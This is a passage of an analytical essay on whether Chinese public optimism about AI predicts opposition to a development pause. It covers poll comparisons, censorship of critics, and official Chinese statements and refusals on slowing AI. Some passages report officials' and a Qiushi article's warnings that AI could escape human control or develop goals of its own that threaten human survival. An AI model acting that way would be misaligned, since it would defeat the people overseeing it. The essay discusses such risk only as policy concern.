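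Other people argue, without mentioning polls, that America can't safely slow down. In July 2026, Sacks again called for light regulation, this time citing a Chinese model that had beaten the best American systems on several benchmarks (Axios, *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation*, 2026). Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, said in September that America would lose its edge over China if it adopted a moratorium (Qi, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, 2026). Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, describes an argument he often hears, that America should slow down but can't unless China does, and China won't.

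The optimism figures could support the claim that China won't slow down, through an argument like this:

1. Most people in China like AI.
2. People who like AI don't want anyone to restrain its development.
3. The Chinese government therefore faces no public pressure for a pause.
4. Without public pressure, the government will not restrain AI.

China may well not press for a pause, but the Ipsos figures support only the claim that people there like AI. The rest of the argument needs separate evidence.

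### What people in China have said about a pause

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter that asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. *Voices from China on “Pause Giant AI Experiments”* (2023), from the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence, describes an anonymous online questionnaire about the letter, which 566 people across China had answered by 4 April. Of these, 27.4% supported the pause and another 5.65% wanted six months without any research on large models, so about 33% favoured some kind of pause. About 31% were against, and 30% thought a pause would not work. Some of that 30% may still have liked the idea, so sympathy for a pause could have been higher than 33%.

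Of the same respondents, 86% expected continued research and use of large models to be good for society. If everyone answered both questions, at least 19% of the sample (86 + 33 − 100) expected good results and still wanted a pause. That is at least 58% of the 33% who wanted one.

A year later, Corvino and Li asked their Tsinghua and Peking students about pausing the development of large-scale AI systems worldwide for at least six months. 35% were in favour, 43% were against and 21% were neutral or uncertain. Since 80% of the students expected AI to do more good than harm, at least 15% of all the students must have been optimists who supported a pause. In both surveys, therefore, a substantial minority liked AI but still wanted it restrained.

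Neither sample represents the Chinese public. In the 2023 survey, 92% of respondents already knew about large AI models, and its first author, Zeng Yi, signed the open letter. Even if the sample had been random, its margin of error would have been about 4 points, too wide to tell 33% from 31%.

Corvino and Li recruited through the "Treehole" forums, which only current students at each university can use. They paid participants 3 to 20 yuan, and students had to give their WeChat IDs to receive the money. Responses were otherwise anonymous, but a nervous student might reasonably have doubted that, and list experiments are designed to remove this kind of doubt. Corvino and Li considered most of their questions apolitical, except those on government regulation and cooperation with the United States.

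American pollsters asked about a pause in 2023, and Corvino and Li give their results for comparison.

| Poll | Respondents | For a pause | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence, 2023 | 566 people in China | 33% | 31% |
| Corvino and Li, 2024 | 1,028 students in Beijing | 35% | 43% |
| YouGov, 2023 | US adults | 58–61% | 19–23% |
| Rethink Priorities, 2023 | US adults | 51% | 25% |

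Americans were clearly keener on a pause, but the gap between the students and the American adults was 16 to 26 points, compared with 44 points on the Ipsos benefits question in 2024. This comparison is rough, because the questions were worded differently and the samples were very different. Still, a third of respondents in both Chinese surveys backed a pause, while only 10% of Ipsos's Chinese respondents disagreed that AI products have more benefits than drawbacks. Using the Ipsos figure to predict support for a pause would therefore have given far too low an estimate.

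An optimist about AI might want a pause for several reasons. Supporters in the 2023 survey wrote that large models were opaque, that people might lose control of them or misuse them, and that development was moving too fast for regulators. Only 17% of the students thought AI could threaten the human race, so at least half of those who wanted a pause must have had other reasons. Qian argues in Asterisk that some enthusiasm is really a fear of being left behind. If so, a worldwide pause might be a relief, because nobody could get ahead while it lasted.

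These polls predate the wide use of AI agents and the American laboratories' own calls for a slowdown in 2026. Newer Chinese polls on a pause or on superintelligence may exist, but 2026 articles about Chinese attitudes toward AI still cite the general figures on benefits and risks.

In a Politico poll in September 2026, 63% of Americans saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. However, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that Americans were split on whether it would be acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind other countries. If many people who fear extinction are unwilling to risk falling behind, then general attitudes toward AI are a poor guide to support for a pause in the United States as well as in China. It would be useful to poll people in China separately on a pause by China alone and on one that also bound the United States.

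### Support for regulation

Support for rules is much higher than support for a pause. In the 2023 survey, 91% wanted a mandatory framework for ethics, safety and governance, covering every large model used in social services. So did 83% of those who opposed the pause and 81% of those who worked on large models. Among the students, 85% agreed that the Chinese government should regulate AI and 6% disagreed.

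These answers are further evidence that people can like AI and want limits on it, but not that they want a pause, because a developer can obey safety rules and keep training larger models. China has regulated AI since 2021, so the students were endorsing something the government already did. Corvino and Li acknowledge that support for regulation suits official preferences. But they point out that it was also high in the United States, at 55% to 82% depending on the question, so there is no need to assume the students were insincere.

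The Melbourne study suggests that many people in China are satisfied with the rules they have. KPMG reports that 63% believe AI regulation is required and 69% believe current safeguards are sufficient, so at least 32% believe both. Only 49% are aware of any AI regulations or policies in their country, so at least 20% consider the safeguards sufficient without knowing of any such rules. This looks more like general trust than a judgement about the safeguards.

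People are more demanding about particular harms, and 86% want laws and action against AI-generated misinformation. But the satisfaction with current safeguards is better evidence for a lack of public demand for a pause than anything in the Ipsos Monitor. Someone who likes AI products may still have reasons to want a pause, but has little reason to want one if they think the existing protections are adequate.

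### What happens to discontent

Even if many people in China wanted a pause, they would have great difficulty pressing the government for one. In *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, Wang (2026) attributes the lack of public resistance to "control, not consent". She writes that since Xi Jinping came to power in 2012, the government has crushed independent non-governmental organisations, imprisoned human rights lawyers and silenced labour activists. China also permits no independent trade unions, and The New York Times counts unions among the most vocal critics of AI in the West.

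Censors have deleted more than posts about self-driving crashes. Wang reports that they have also removed articles that asked whether China was becoming an "AI island", cut off from the rest of the world, or warned that AI would lower the quality of creative work. Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua University, criticised facial recognition in the Beijing subway in 2019 and later a proposed national system of online identification. The authorities deleted her posts and suspended her social media account, and state media attacked her. Surveillance and loss of privacy, the AI risk that Corvino and Li's students most often ranked first, is therefore one of the riskiest subjects to protest about.

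Under these conditions, the absence of a campaign for a pause is weak evidence of what people want. Suppose an observer initially thinks the public is equally likely to be content or worried. In an open society, the chance of seeing no campaign might be 90% if people are content and 20% if they are worried. Seeing no campaign would then raise the probability that they are content from 50% to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.2), or 82%. If repression makes those chances 99% and 95%, the probability rises only to 51%.

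Wang's evidence therefore weakens the case for reading Chinese silence as approval, but it strengthens the prediction that no organised movement for a pause will appear. That prediction would hold even if Chinese respondents were as pessimistic about AI as Americans.

Some discontent does reach officials and courts. Wang says people can discuss lost jobs and scams in public, especially when they frame these as matters of responsible governance. A Chinese court recently ruled that AI taking over an employee's job was not a lawful reason for a company to fire him, in line with the 2025 arbitration rulings on retraining. The New York Times reports that in January 2026 state media promised a government plan on AI and employment, and that officials have ordered companies to keep users from becoming dependent on AI companions.

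In other cases, complaints achieved little. Driverless taxis spread despite taxi drivers' fears for their jobs. A Chinese feminist group drew attention to openly available tutorials for making sexually explicit deepfakes, but attempts to have such images taken down failed.

In these few examples, the authorities were most responsive when they could help people without holding back the technology. A company can keep an employee on and still use AI, but a taxi driver who wants driverless cars off the road is asking the government to reverse its own policy. A pause would be a far larger request. Even in the successful cases, it is hard to know how much public feeling mattered, since a judge may just have applied labour law.

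Some researchers inside Chinese laboratories also have misgivings about the race. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the AI company DeepSeek, wrote in a blog post that went viral in September 2026 that AI would soon match his specialised work. He is uneasy about the result of the race, but *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) quotes him as saying that he carries on because other companies would build the same systems if he stopped. He also broke off a passage about a communist future because he feared it would not get past the censors. Liu wants the most advanced AI to be open and cheap, and above all not controlled by the American company Anthropic.

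### Restraint without public demand

The last part of the argument depends on the Chinese government restraining AI only if the public pushes it to, but a government that can ignore public pressure can also act on its own. When Meta tried to buy the Chinese AI company Manus, the authorities barred Manus executives from leaving the country during an investigation and eventually blocked the deal. Wang also notes that Beijing can move quickly against AI products it considers harmful.

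Climate policy offers a precedent for a change in Chinese leaders' priorities. Chan (2026) argues in *How China became climate-pilled* that Chinese policymakers came to believe in the dangers of climate change after a turning point in the late 2000s, and that AI safety likewise has to become a domestic priority rather than a foreign demand. The parallel is limited because clean technology gave China new export industries and reduced its dependence on imported oil, while a pause in AI would mean giving up growth, at least for a time.

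Chinese leaders have spoken about losing control of AI more often than readers of the optimism figures might expect. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligence, collected their statements in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). In 2023, China's ambassador to the United Nations said that humanity must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". In July 2026, Xi called for measures "to forestall loss of control" and said AI should remain under human control. In September, the country's main standards body for cybersecurity and AI warned that self-improving systems might develop faster than people can anticipate or control.

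Some scientists go further. Zeng Yi told a commentator from the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, that it was better to "slow down a bit" on superintelligence to lay a foundation for safety. *China Daily* published the interview in English as *Superintelligence development* (2026), with a note that the views were not necessarily its own. Its publication in a state newspaper suggests that established scientists can publicly raise the idea of slowing down.

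In November 2026 an article in the Party's theoretical journal, *Qiushi*, warned that AI could develop goals of its own in an "intelligence explosion" and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, considers this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. But the article did not call for slowing down, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

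The same doubt applies to most of the official statements. MIRI selected them as promising signs, and a leader can call for human control without accepting any limit on development. Xi's July speech also promoted the spread of AI. According to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), he presented a new international organisation for AI infrastructure and capacity, aimed at the Global South, as a milestone.

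"Human control" may not mean what foreign readers expect. Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, asks whose control Xi means. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security, and Lee argues that the leadership's immediate concern is the Party's command over information and social order. Her best evidence is a September essay by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security. Chen listed six categories of AI risk, starting with political security, and called for stronger Party leadership, tighter governance of data and more domestic technology. He did not propose slowing development. Lee judges that Chinese specialists in the risks of the most advanced systems have much less authority than the security and industrial ministries.

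Direct Chinese responses to proposals for a slowdown have been negative. After Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called in September 2026 for companies to slow the advance of their models, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson warned against "fear-mongering", as Xinhua reported in *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). At a forum in Hong Kong in December, Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, said that "development is paramount", according to *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026).

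The reasons given for these refusals have little to do with public enthusiasm. The Chinese experts Qi interviewed saw the American debate as an attempt to contain China. An analyst quoted in The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026) said that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies and called AI a "core sovereignty capability". The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) also cites confidence in the state, since officials who believe they can shut down a rogue system and arrest those responsible have less reason to stop in advance.

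Some of these objections depend on the terms of a deal. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to reject any agreement that leaves it permanently in second place, but thinks the United States could encourage a mutual agreement by threatening trade restrictions. If he is right, China's answer will depend on what the United States offers and threatens, and a poll about AI products won't help predict it.

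Pessimism about AI has not led to a pause in the United States either. Americans are among the most pessimistic people surveyed, and they have the independent unions, campaign groups and courts that Wang finds China lacks. Yet before Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, President Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and Lee reports that he called efforts to constrain it a "sick conspiracy". The two governments agreed to hold talks on superintelligence and to set up an incident-reporting channel, but neither agreed to slow down.
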